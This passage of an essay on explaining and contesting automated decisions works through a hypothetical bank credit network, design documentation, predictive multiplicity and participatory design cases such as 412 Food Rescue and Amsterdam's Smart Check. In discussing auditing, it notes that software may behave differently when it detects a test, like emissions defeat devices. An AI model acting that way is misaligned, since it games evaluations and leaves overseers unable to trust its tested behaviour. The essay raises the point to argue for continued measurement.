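Strandburg (2019) points out in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that larger organisations divide the work of making decisions. Agenda setters choose the goals, rulemakers turn the goals into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to cases. At the bank, these are the management, the developers, and the software or loan officer. Discussions of explanation often consider only one decision-maker and one affected person, but the people in these roles all need explanations from one another too. A loan officer who doesn't know that the score leaves out job changes, for instance, cannot correct for it.

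Strandburg compares the developers' work to rulemaking, the procedure by which American agencies turn a statute into detailed rules and give reasons for them. She concludes that information about a tool's design, function and use can serve many of the same purposes as those reasons. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, are more optimistic. They think that governments can use machine learning and still meet legal and public demands for transparency, and that it is enough to explain an algorithm's "purpose, design, and basic functioning".

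A Finnish case shows that a legal authority can find fault with a design. *Crafting Digital Transparency* (Koulu, 2021) describes a website where unemployed people had to enter information to receive benefits. The employment authority had tested it only on laptops, and important content did not appear on phones, which most job seekers used. People who left the hidden parts blank then faced punitive debt recovery. The Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of official conduct, held that the constitutional principle of good administration required the authority to consider how people would reach the site. A test plan would have given him nearly all the evidence he needed for this finding.

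Design choices are easier to challenge when a public body makes them. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and defend the result in court. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* warns that design choices in official software can escape this process and become "invisible policymaking", and suggests that some of them should go through formal rulemaking. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, considers the new problems that arise when courts review rules that agencies made with machine learning. A private bank has no duty to invite comments on its network, so a refused applicant's lawyer needs a specific law, such as one on discrimination, credit or data protection, that makes a particular design choice unlawful.

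### Reading the bank's design file

Suppose a court orders the bank to hand over the design file of its ten-number network. The lawyer starts with the purpose, which was to reduce losses from unpaid loans. But the developers counted a borrower as a defaulter after one payment more than 30 days late, even if she later repaid everything, which makes default a poor measure of loss. This definition may also explain why the network penalises a short stay at an address, since people who have just moved sometimes miss a bill sent to their old one.

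The training data came from 10,000 past loans. Only 200 of these went to people who had lived at their address for less than two years, because branch managers used to turn most such applicants away. Thirty of the 200 (15 per cent) counted as defaulters, compared with 12 per cent of the other borrowers. With so few cases, the true rate for recent movers could plausibly be from 10 to 20 per cent, so the difference may be due to chance. Lehr and Ohm warn that a model can learn such chance differences as if they were real patterns, and that this can hurt minorities in particular because data about them are often less reliable.

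The file also contains emails about the inputs. The developers first included the applicant's country of birth, but the legal department told them to remove it, and the predictions got worse. The developers then added years at the address and noted that this recovered most of the loss. These emails give the lawyer evidence that years at the address served as a substitute for origin, which a weight of −1 could not show her. Even without the emails, Kroll would expect a proper review to question the input. His example is a model that judges borrowers by their clothes. Good clothes may go along with a good income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, and he thinks a critical review should reject such a model.

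According to meeting minutes, the bank set the threshold at 1 to keep new lending within the year's budget. If the bank told the applicant that she was too great a risk, it gave her the wrong reason for the cut-off. But knowing the real reason doesn't help her much, because with a score of −0.5 she would still have been refused at a threshold of 0.

The bank's developers reported that the network was right in 92 per cent of cases, but they had measured this on the same loans they used to train it. Lehr and Ohm consider that the least rigorous kind of test. Cross-validation, in which analysts repeatedly train on part of the data and check the result on the rest, is better, and a test on cases held back from training is best. They advise lawmakers who require accuracy tests to specify which kind they mean. The developers also never checked how often the network was wrong about recent movers.

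The lawyer has found all this without following any calculations, and a regulator could do a lot with it. But she still doesn't know what rule the bank applied to her client.

### Two networks from one file

In the Finnish case, the design fault led directly to each person's loss, because a question that did not appear on the phone went unanswered. At the bank, training comes between the design and the decision. It starts from random weights, and a different start can lead to a different network. Suppose a second run, with the same past loans and the same settings, ends with

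h1 = max(0, a − 2)

h2 = max(0, b − 1.5)

and again a score of h1 − h2 and a threshold of 1. This network rewards income above 20,000 euros and penalises debts above 15,000. Years at the address have no effect at all.

The refused applicant earns 30,000 euros and owes 15,000. In the second network, h1 is therefore 1 and h2 is 0, so her score is 1 and she gets the loan. Another applicant earns 25,000 euros, owes nothing and has lived at his address for five years. He scores 1.5 in the original network and gets a loan, but he scores 0.5 in the second and is refused.

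Now suppose the bank tests both networks on 100 borrowers whose loans played no part in training, and each network is wrong about ten of them. They may be wrong about the same ten people, in which case they never disagree. They may also be wrong about different people. Since the only possible decisions are to lend or to refuse, the networks disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreements = errors of the first + errors of the second − 2 × shared errors

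If two neural networks each misjudge 10 of the same 100 loan applicants and have no errors in common, they are equally accurate but disagree about 20 applicants. One in five people would therefore get a different answer depending on which network the bank used. This kind of disagreement between equally accurate models is called predictive multiplicity. Giving more weight to one kind of error may not make either network better, because each could approve five people who would default and reject five who would repay.

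The design file would be the same for both networks, with the same purpose, past cases, inputs, threshold and accuracy. It is consistent with either refusing this applicant a loan or granting her one. The lawyer can see from the list of inputs that her address could have affected the decision, but not whether it did.

Kroll could reply that the file was incomplete. He says developers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses random numbers. If the bank had also recorded the starting weights, an expert could repeat the training and get exactly the network that refused the applicant. In that sense a complete file does determine the rule, but nobody could work out the rule by reading the file. The expert would have to run the training, which would only give her the same table of weights that the bank could have given her at the start. A bank also cannot defend a refusal by citing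 the starting weights, because they are random numbers.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three kinds of choice in building a model. Some are intentional and rest on knowledge of the subject, some follow convention, and some are arbitrary, like the random starting values. They count two models as rivals if both come from the same selection process and the same data and differ only in such choices. They argue that the rivals have an equal claim to be right unless the bank has a good reason to prefer its own model. The bank can explain why it chose the process, but that explanation supports every rival equally.

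They also prove that when rival models disagree about whether to approve a person, the probability that a randomly drawn model is wrong about that person is at least as large as the minority's share. Suppose the bank trains ten networks, and seven would refuse the applicant while three would lend to her. Three are wrong if her true chance of repaying justifies refusal, and seven are wrong if it justifies a loan, so at least 30 per cent are wrong either way. This assumes that the data about her are correct, and a small sample of rival models tends to underestimate the minority's share.

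The 30 per cent describes the process of building networks, not this one refusal, which may still be right. But the applicant's lawyer can use it to ask why the bank's network should prevail over the three that would have approved the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to tell applicants how the rival networks split in their case. The bank should draw the rivals at random and without looking at the applicant's data, since otherwise it could pick ones that agree with its own network.

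In the bank's example, chance decided whether a person's address mattered at all, which is harder to defend than the arbitrariness of a speed limit. A limit of 50 could just as well have been 55, and drivers still have to keep to it, but they can read it before they set off, and the choice affects only those who drive at between 50 and 55. The bank could reduce the problem by training several networks and sending every applicant for whom their results differ to a loan officer, a design choice that would be well worth recording.

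### A careful process and a wrong refusal

Even without rival models, a good process doesn't show that the bank treated this applicant correctly. If the network is wrong about ten people in every 100, the same design file covers those ten and the other 90. It contains nothing about the repaid debt that the bank forgot to delete from one applicant's record.

Inscrutable tools are especially risky for people with unusual circumstances. Strandburg, who is otherwise hopeful about explaining design, thinks such tools make it harder to judge whether criteria will work for unusual cases or in new situations. An experienced loan officer who reads a written rule about short stays will soon think of someone who sold her house to look after a parent. With a large network, the officer has no rule to read, and the developers don't know which exceptions to ask her about. Strandburg considers this barrier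 between data scientists and subject experts another drawback of inscrutability.

Lehr and Ohm concede that one can always explain a prediction by saying that it came from optimising the chosen goal, but they think this leaves most legal demands for reasons unmet, since it amounts to little more than "because the algorithm said so". They are just as doubtful about explaining a single prediction by changing one fact. If a young man had been a woman of 35, they argue, nearly everything else in that person's life would have been different too, so nobody can hold the rest constant. This is a good objection to claims about what would happen to a person in the world, but it does not apply to rerunning the network with one number changed, which is often what a lawyer disputing a refusal needs.

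Kroll goes further and says that information about design decisions always meets the key requirements of a meaningful explanation. But European law now demands the principles "actually applied" to a person's data, and the bank's file contains only those its developers intended to apply. Kroll opposes an individual right to explanation, partly because letters to individuals do nothing about discrimination between groups. He is right about that, but a regulator who finds that the network treats groups fairly still doesn't know whether it was right about one applicant.

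Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, whom Strandburg quotes, argue that institutions should justify their design choices to regulators with real powers instead of to individuals. This would give the file to people who can use it, but the applicant would depend on a regulator taking an interest in her case.

Besides keeping design records, Kroll wants people to measure what a system does in use, because designers cannot foresee everything and the world changes after they finish. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho suggest that an agency have officials decide a random sample of cases by hand, then compare their decisions with the software's. If the bank did the same, it would sometimes lend to people the network would have refused, and it could see whether they repaid. The comparison would help show how good the network is, but only the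 few applicants in the sample would get a decision from a person.

### What a file leaves out

Koulu, who teaches law at the University of Helsinki, doubts that the law requires companies to explain their designs. The GDPR obliges them to build transparency into how they process personal data. European regulators have interpreted this largely as a duty to present information clearly, and they suggest performance indicators that companies can use to show they comply. A bank can satisfy such indicators with a well-written privacy notice, without anyone having to find out how its developers settled their disagreements.

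Koulu is interested in those disagreements. She describes design as a social process in which people negotiate, compromise within a budget and make assumptions about future users. Drawing on the political theorist Langdon Winner, she adds that the options nobody raised can matter as much as the ones people discussed. A design file is a poor source for these omissions. The Finnish authority probably had no record of a decision to exclude phones, because nobody seems to have thought of them. A lawyer has to compare the file with the lives of the people affected to notice what is missing.

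Koulu also warns that a process can become a rubber stamp. The bank's file could run to 300 pages, with every stage signed, and still define a defaulter as anyone who was once 31 days late. A court that looks mainly at whether the bank followed its own procedure might be satisfied by the signatures. Koulu still regards openness about design as "a start", and would add access to the design process itself.

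### Building a system that can answer later

Loredan reads the GDPR more generously. Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default, so companies must build in safeguards when they choose how to process data and apply them during the processing. She argues that explainability is one of these safeguards. A company should give people a general explanation before the system decides about them and, if they ask, an individual one afterwards. She also expects the company to document all its design choices "from day one", including why it chose a particular explanation method.

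Her model for the general explanation partly confirms Koulu's criticism. It covers the system's purpose, basic logic, data sources, main influences, possible outcomes and the person's rights, but leaves out the alternatives the designers rejected. Those would appear only in the company's internal documents, which a regulator might see but the applicant probably would not.

Article 25 adds a duty that applies while the bank can still choose its model. A deep network's complexity was already known when the bank chose it over other options, even if the bank later presents that complexity as an unfortunate fact. Loredan concludes that a company cannot excuse itself by saying that an explanation is technically impossible. But Article 25 also lets companies take account of cost, risk and the state of the art, so the bank could argue that a deep network with approximate explanations was a reasonable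 choice. Loredan's sample explanations name the features that carried most weight. For a deep network, somebody has to compute these after the decision, and the results are uncertain.

Metikoš makes a similar proposal for courts in his dissertation, *Enabling contestation*. He accepts that some opaque models are hard to explain faithfully and that developers' trade secrets may prevent disclosure, so he wants judiciaries to take technical and organisational measures while a system is still in development. On this view, the right to an explanation is both a procedure that starts when a litigant complains and a requirement that the system itself has to meet.

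This gives design a different role than in Kroll's argument. The design determines whether anyone will be able to explain the decision, but the record of it doesn't replace that explanation. The bank would need to store the version of the network and the data behind every refusal, let an applicant's expert try other values, and train rival networks before the launch. None of these is difficult to plan in advance, but a bank that has overwritten an old version of its network cannot rerun the refusals that version produced. Developers would also need to know what to build, and the law is vague about this. Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2026) compared the rules for AI in courts in the EU, Brazil and China, and found little guidance on what explainability requires in substance.

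### Which legal questions the file can answer

| Question | Does the design file answer it? |
|---|---|
| Was the purpose lawful, and did the target match it? | Yes, if the developers recorded both |
| Did the bank feed in a fact that the law forbids it to use? | Yes, but not whether the network inferred that fact from other inputs |
| Did the bank test the network properly before using it? | Yes |
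| Does the network put a group at a disadvantage? | Only if the file contains results for that group; otherwise someone has to measure them |
| Were the applicant's own data correct? | No, she needs to see what the bank stored about her |
| Did her address contribute to the refusal? | No, an expert has to examine or run the network |
| Would an equally good network have lent to her? | No, someone has to train rival networks |
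| Should the bank have made an exception for her? | No, a person with the power to overrule the score has to consider her circumstances |

A missing file can also help the applicant. If the bank can't show why it chose its target or how it tested the network, her lawyer can argue that the bank had no grounds for relying on the score. Whether that is enough to win depends on who has to prove what, and in many disputes the applicant has to present at least an initial case herself.

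Winning a challenge to the design may not get her the loan either. If a court rejects the bank's definition of a defaulter, the bank has to relabel its past cases and train a new network, and the new network may produce the same result. Her lawyer should therefore ask for both a change to the design, which will mainly benefit later applicants, and a fresh decision on her client's application by someone who doesn't rely on the old score.

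## The argument that participation restores human values

If the Finnish employment authority had asked a few job seekers to try its website, one of them would probably have taken out a phone. The authority could then have fixed the missing questions before anyone had to repay benefits. Supporters of participatory design expect this kind of help from the people a system affects. In participatory design, those people, or the professionals who will use the system, do more than comment on it: they can influence what it does. Some supporters make a larger claim, that participation can bring human values back into decisions that organisations have handed over to software. Their argument runs as follows:

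1. Whoever designs a decision system builds values into it.
2. Automation leaves this work to developers and the organisations that employ them.
3. The people the system affects can say what they value.
4. Designers can build what those people say into the system.
5. A system designed in this way is therefore closer to human values, and more legitimate, than one that developers designed alone.

Brey (2009) defends the first premise as the "embedded values" approach to technology. The law professor Alessandro Mantelero makes an early version of the wider argument in *Can a black box be trusted?* (2018), written for HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute. He argues that developers' view of society shapes their algorithms, and that transparency and audits can only partly correct this afterwards, because companies protect their secrets and audits can become a formality. He wants people to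 assess a system's values early in its development, and a committee modelled on existing ethics committees to identify the values at stake in each application.

The conclusion contains two separate claims, one about people's values and one about legitimacy. A system is close to people's values if it decides roughly as they would want. It is legitimate if even those who dislike a decision have good reason to accept the organisation's authority to make it that way. A wise developer working alone could build a system that is close to people's values but not legitimate, and a fair vote could make a system legitimate even if many voters were unhappy with the result.

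### What there was to restore

The word "restore" fits badly with the first premise. If designers always build in values, an automated decision already contains human values, namely those of the designers and their employers. The complaint is really about whose values count, since the bank's wish to lose less money is as human as the applicant's wish for a fair hearing.

"Restore" also suggests that people decided better before the software arrived. At the bank, branch managers used to turn away most applicants who had recently moved. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit, Kahng and colleagues, 2019) describes something similar at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose dispatchers decided which organisations would get donated food. A fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Nobody had planned this, and the paper attributes it to factors such as dispatchers' tendency to remember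 organisations they had recently supplied. Restoring the old decisions would have brought back habits that nobody defended. The employees also disagreed about priorities, such as whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations, and discovered this only during the research.

Automation can still mean losing what workers know about the people they serve. One employee pointed out that a dispatcher may know the people at a certain place love peaches and make peach pies, information no algorithm would ever have. A loan officer can likewise hear why an applicant moved house. People can also lose their say over how they work, and participatory design began in response to that loss.

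### From trade unions to society in the loop

In the late 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions and researchers started joint projects because they feared that computers would replace skilled workers or reduce them to minding machines. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces the principles back to these projects. Designers had to learn how people did their work, and workers had to learn what the technology could do. The researchers wanted computers to be tools that skilled workers controlled, not systems that workers had to fit into. They also accepted that workplaces are full of conflicts that design cannot solve.

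The unions gave the workers bargaining power. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, contrast this with the United States, where large corporations brought users into the design of office technology in the 1970s and 1980s to improve products and save time and money. Customers benefited somewhat, but participants did not necessarily gain anything and were unlikely to gain power. The refused applicant is in a weaker position than either group. She has no union, and she never uses the bank's software, so the bank doesn't need her help to make it convenient.

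Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, describe a method for considering human values throughout a design. It combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which designers repeat as they work. At the bank, designers would begin the conceptual investigation by asking whom the network affects and where their interests conflict. In the empirical one, they would find out how applicants and loan officers see those conflicts. In the technical one, they would examine which features of the network help or harm these people, for instance whether it has an input for rent paid on time. The method considers people like the applicant, who are affected by a system they don't use. But it doesn't necessarily give her a vote, since designers can carry out all three investigations and then decide by themselves.

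In *Society-in-the-Loop*, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan (2017) moves the question from the workplace to politics. He starts from the "human in the loop", a person who supervises a system. The supervisor can be held responsible and can catch mistakes, for example when a typing error makes a loan applicant look too young for credit but the photograph shows an adult. This works when everyone agrees on the goal, as with a pilot watching over an autopilot. It is not enough for software that steers millions of cars, because people disagree about how much risk to shift from passengers to pedestrians. Rahwan therefore adds a social contract, the idea from political philosophy that the power to govern rests on the consent of the governed. Society would have to decide how to trade its values against each other, who benefits and who is harmed.

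Rahwan takes up the journalist Walter Lippmann's objection that ordinary people could not know enough to decide questions of policy. He grants much of this but replies that experts alone cannot dictate what a society should value. He also says his proposal works more like public feedback on legislation than like feedback on frequent small decisions. In lending, society could decide whether banks may consider addresses, but somebody else would still have to check the refusal of a particular applicant.

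Rahwan and his co-authors built a public survey, the Moral Machine, to find out what people expect of driverless cars. By 2017 it had collected over 30 million decisions about accident dilemmas. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used the data to build a program that settles such dilemmas by a kind of vote. Its developers called it a proof of concept, and some of them were already applying the approach to the food donations in Pittsburgh.

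### How the food charity's algorithm works

When a shop or another donor offers surplus food to 412 Food Rescue, a volunteer drives it to an organisation such as a food pantry. Somebody has to choose which organisation gets the food. Choosing the nearest one saves the volunteer time, but another may serve poorer people or may have waited longer for a donation.

Lee and colleagues invited staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to help build an algorithm for this choice. They settled on eight factors: travel time, the number of people an organisation serves, local access to fresh food, local income, the local poverty rate, the time since the organisation last received a donation, the total it has recently received, and the type of food. They left out addresses and types of organisation because these might have prompted biased answers.

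Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and said which of the two should get the food. From these answers a program learned a separate model for each person:

μ = β1·x1 + β2·x2 + … + βn·xn

The x's are facts about a possible recipient, scaled from 0 to 1, and the β's are the weights the program learned for that person. μ is the model's estimate of how strongly the person would favour the recipient. Suppose a volunteer's model has a weight of 3 on poverty and −2 on travel time. A pantry with a poverty value of 0.8 and a travel value of 0.5 scores 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. A nearer pantry in a richer area, with values of 0.4 and 0.1, scores 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, so the model ranks it lower. The method also allows for chance variation, because people do not always choose consistently.

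Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Fifteen completed this stage, looked at graphs of their own rule and the learned model, and went through the cases where the two differed. Ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rule.

In the finished system, 23 models represent 23 people. When a donation arrives, each model ranks all eligible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with reasons, and makes the final choice.

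The researchers tested the algorithm by replaying 1,760 donations from five months of 2018:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 = all equal, 100 = one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

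The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas without longer drives. But this was a simulation, so it didn't test whether drivers would accept the trips or whether pantries would have to turn food away. The researchers accounted for opening hours and types of food, but dispatchers may have had other good reasons for their choices.

More importantly, the researchers compared their algorithm with the dispatchers and with random choice (which was even more equal, at 32 on the Gini index), but not with an algorithm that developers had designed alone. A programmer who decided to favour poor areas and organisations that had waited a long time might have got similar figures. The test is good evidence that a consistent rule can beat a dispatcher's memory, but it can't show how much participation added.

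The evidence on legitimacy comes from interviews. Participants said that the process made the algorithm seem fairer to them, and about half came to view the charity more favourably. One volunteer trusted the charity less because she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her, though she still called the algorithm fair. Her reaction is encouraging because she had learned something about the charity that she could object to, which suggests that taking part did more than reassure people.

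### Who sets the weights

412 Food Rescue's algorithm combines rankings by Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. With three possible recipients, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Suppose three groups rank the recipients like this:

| Group | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | A | B | C |
| Recipient organisations | B | C | A |
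| Volunteers | B | A | C |

B wins with 5 points, against 3 for A and 1 for C. Now suppose the donors' vote counts four times, perhaps because there would be no food without them. A gets 8 points from the donors and 1 from the volunteers, and B gets 4 from the donors and 2 from each of the other groups. A now wins by 9 to 8, although nobody has changed their mind. If the donors' vote counts *w* times, A has 2*w* + 1 points and B has *w* + 4, so A wins when *w* is above 3.

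Somebody must therefore choose the weights, even if they choose equal ones, and no ranking of recipients can determine what they should be. In Pittsburgh the participants chose the weights themselves. On average they gave the staff 46 per cent of the voting power, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Nearly all of them, including the donors, put donors last or joint last, because donors have no part in the process once the food has left.

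This is much better than leaving the weights to a programmer, but somebody still had to decide whom to ask. The people who eat the food had no votes. Many have no regular access to email or a phone, and the recipient organisations often can't reach them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and planned to include them later.

Whoever decides which options go on the list can also affect the result without casting a vote. Suppose the staff join the vote with the real weights and rank the three recipients A, B, C. B wins with 143 points, against 133 for A and 24 for C. If C then closes for the day and drops off the list, a first place earns 1 point and a second place nothing, and A beats B by 57 to 43, so removing an option that had no chance of winning changes the winner.

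### People who want none of the options

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) object to the idea that people can express their values by ranking the available options. Their example is San Francisco, where from 2011 families ranked the schools they wanted and an algorithm met as many of these preferences as places allowed. The school district hoped for mixed classrooms and fairer access to good schools. But by 2018 segregation had worsened, families found the system hard to use, and the district voted to redesign it.

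Robertson and Salehi identify three assumptions behind such systems: that people have fixed preferences among the options, that these preferences cover everything they care about, and that adding them up shows what is best for the group. The city had 72 elementary schools, and families with time to visit them could form better-informed preferences. Parents without a car could not realistically choose a distant school with no bus. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods that lacked them, which parents could not express by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had got their family's first choice, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated.

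The same could happen at the bank. If it asks applicants only whether years at an address should count for more or less than years in a job, they can't tell it to count rent paid on time.

The objection is stronger against rankings than against participation in general. San Francisco's parents supplied the algorithm's inputs by ranking schools, but this gave them no say in its design. Robertson and Salehi themselves want more participation. They suggest holding public discussions, letting families say how much they care about distance or language teaching, and letting them influence the order in which groups of children get priority. They also report that a doctoral student's simulations helped persuade the district to reject a change in the priority order that would have made access less equal. They would like families to have such tools. They accept simple preferences where people have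 fairly equal power and resources.

### People who disagree with each other and with themselves

Asking participants better questions won't make them agree. In *It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm*, Webb, Patel and colleagues (2019) gave people a problem about sharing out a limited resource and several algorithms that could solve it. Participants had identical information but preferred different algorithms and defended them differently, though they consistently appealed to moral considerations and to the context.

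A supporter can answer that votes and negotiations exist because people disagree. That answer supports the system's legitimacy, because people often accept a fair vote that they lost. It gives weaker support to the claim that the system comes closer to human values. The volunteer who cared most about poverty got a system closer to the average participant's values, and perhaps further from her own than one that a single sympathetic developer could have built.

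A single person can also hold conflicting views. A decision-maker at the charity favoured poor areas when she wrote her scoring rule, but she put travel time first when she compared pairs of recipients, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model learned from her comparisons. A representative of a recipient organisation chose his written rule, even though it predicted only 76 per cent of his new choices and his learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought a policy should rest on principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

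Both had defensible reasons, so neither method directly reveals what a person values. Using only the comparisons would have given the charity a different policy from asking only for rules. Lee and colleagues sensibly showed people both results and let them choose. Asking 10,000 people one question each online would be cheaper but would give nobody the chance to reconsider.

### Participation as cover

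An organisation can also invite people to take part after it has made its decisions. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane and colleagues, calls this danger "participation-washing". The paper distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images for a machine-learning company participate through their work, often without any say in what the company builds.

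Birhane and colleagues find an older precedent in the British Empire, which in the 1920s ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs to make colonial orders appear to have local consent. They quote Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 arranged forms of participation on a ladder from manipulation to citizen control: "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process". Some modern motives are similar but milder. For *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who organise participation in machine-learning projects. The interviewees acknowledged that organisations have pragmatic reasons for it, such as improving a system or legitimising its use, though most also had strong personal motives.

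Some organisations abuse participation, but that doesn't refute the case for it, just as rigged elections don't refute the case for voting. It does mean that a bank can't establish legitimacy by reporting that it held workshops. A lawyer should ask which decisions were still open when participants joined, what changed because of them, and whether they could have stopped the project. Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute in Munich, describes communities that give their views on fixed options after developers have defined the problem.

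Some projects meet the demanding test of giving participants the power to refuse. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition. They then withheld the recordings from outside companies because they wanted Māori people to build any technology that used the data and to benefit from it first. By comparison, an applicant on a bank's advisory panel who objects to a project can usually do no more than resign.

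Even real power over a design doesn't give a group authority over everyone else. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation convened by a company cannot substitute for democratic politics, especially where the state uses force. If a panel of Wisconsin residents had helped to design COMPAS, Eric Loomis would still have been entitled to ask whether the law allowed a court to use it. Similarly, a bank's panel could not make discrimination lawful by voting for it.

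*Position: The Right to AI*, by Rashid Mushkani and colleagues, is more ambitious. It proposes a right for individuals and communities to help shape the aims, data and acceptable risks of AI systems that affect their lives. It appeals to the democratic principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. That principle supports giving applicants a voice in how banks score them, but it doesn't establish who may speak for applicants who never came to a meeting.

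### From an agreed value to a trained network

Suppose these difficulties are resolved, and a well-chosen panel with real power agrees that the bank should not count a recent move against applicants. The bank's developers delete years at the address from the inputs and retrain the network. Another input, such as the age of an applicant's bank account, may then take its place, just as years at the address once stood in for country of birth. Rahwan warns more generally that algorithms that learn from experience may shift the agreed trade-offs beyond what their programmers intended.

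Some values never get into the training data. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe the difficulty of fitting messy information about people's circumstances into the structured data that machine learning needs. If the panel says that moving for a better job should count in an applicant's favour, the developers need a column for it, filled in for thousands of past borrowers. The old files have no such column, so the bank will probably end up using the values it has data for.

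The food project had a small version of the problem. Four participants preferred the rules they had written to their learned models because the written rules handled the factors better. In some cases the learned models contained rules that their owners rejected, such as giving steadily more weight to larger organisations. One volunteer's learned model predicted only 56 per cent of their new choices, compared with 50 per cent by chance and 80 per cent for their written rule. People could find such mistakes because each model was a short list of weights that fitted on a few graphs.

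The panel can still test a deep network's results. It could ask for the refusal rates of recent movers and of other applicants with similar incomes and debts, and send the network back if they differ too much. Rahwan wants professional auditors to do this. He adds that testing before launch is not enough, because software may behave differently when it detects a test, as the "defeat devices" in some cars did during emissions tests. So a value can survive training if people can measure it and keep doing so. A wish such as "treat people as individuals" is much harder to protect this way.

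### A legitimate system can still be a black box

The participants in Pittsburgh understood their algorithm unusually well, but this depended on a readable rule with about eight factors, so it can't be credited to participation alone. Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees for the individual models, but chose weighted sums because these were the most accurate and the easiest to explain. Because the rule is simple, the dispatcher's screen can highlight the factors on which each recommended recipient is in the top tenth, and show its Borda score and how each group ranked it. The researchers say that systems with hundreds of factors would need new techniques.

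*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a similar case, a jointly designed method for dividing a budget among projects. Each participant gets a "voting receipt" that shows how the method spent their share of a virtual budget. The receipt is possible because the method follows written steps that track each person's share. If the same citizens had approved a deep network after the same meetings, nobody could have produced such a receipt from its weights.

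Participation can even make a system more complex. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 236 researchers for language models they had trained, received 61 models and combined up to 32 of them in one system. The best combinations outperformed much larger single models. The paper also calls such systems more transparent, which is fair in that outsiders can know who contributed which model and contributors can withdraw theirs. But the three best methods retrained the contributed models to work better together, and explaining why such a system refused someone a loan would mean explaining up to 32 opaque models instead of one.

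The reverse also happens. Anyone can read Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, but no defendant had a say in them.

Participation can still help with explanation indirectly. A panel can insist on a readable model or refuse an input that nobody can defend. Outsiders also notice gaps that insiders overlook. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six people each worked on a map of the organisations that control or oversee an algorithmic system called Avola, starting from its entry in a public register of algorithms. They added missing organisations, and questions where the register didn't explain enough. If a rule looks strange, a record of the panel's discussion may show why people accepted it.

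None of this explains to a person how the system reached its decision about her. *Position: The Right to AI* describes the right to shape AI as broader than the rights to an explanation and to contest a decision, but the broader right can't replace them. When a parliament passes a tax law after a proper vote, the tax office must still show a taxpayer how it calculated her bill. The bank would likewise have to explain its decision to the refused applicant, even if she had sat on its panel and voted for every one of the network's inputs.

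## What happened when people took part in design

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a program to select welfare applications for investigation. The city consulted welfare recipients, chose a readable model, tested it for bias and let journalists examine it. Although these steps cover most of what supporters of participation recommend, officials could not defend the resulting system.

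### Amsterdam's welfare check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam send suspicious applications to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city hoped that Smart Check would flag fewer people than the caseworkers did and find more real errors (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025).

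Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical account by some of the same journalists, points out that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The training cases were therefore very unlike the people Smart Check would assess, and any prejudice in the old investigations could pass into the model.

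City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began. The Council has 15 members, including benefit recipients and people who speak for them. After three meetings the city had cut the number of variables and dropped some that might introduce bias, such as age. But in March 2022 the Council asked the city to end the experiment, and the city carried on without the Council. The Council had written that the project affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

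The argument about proportion is serious. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a program catches 80 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the others. It flags 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones, so four out of five flagged applicants have done nothing wrong. Smart Check also looked for mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so the share of its flags that were wrong may have been lower. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, attributed the Council's opposition to emotion and fear of another scandal, but in its letter the Council gave reasons that the city could have answered.

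The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

### Sharing out wrongful suspicion

The city had to decide what would count as fair. These are the results that Lighthouse Reports gives for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
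|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
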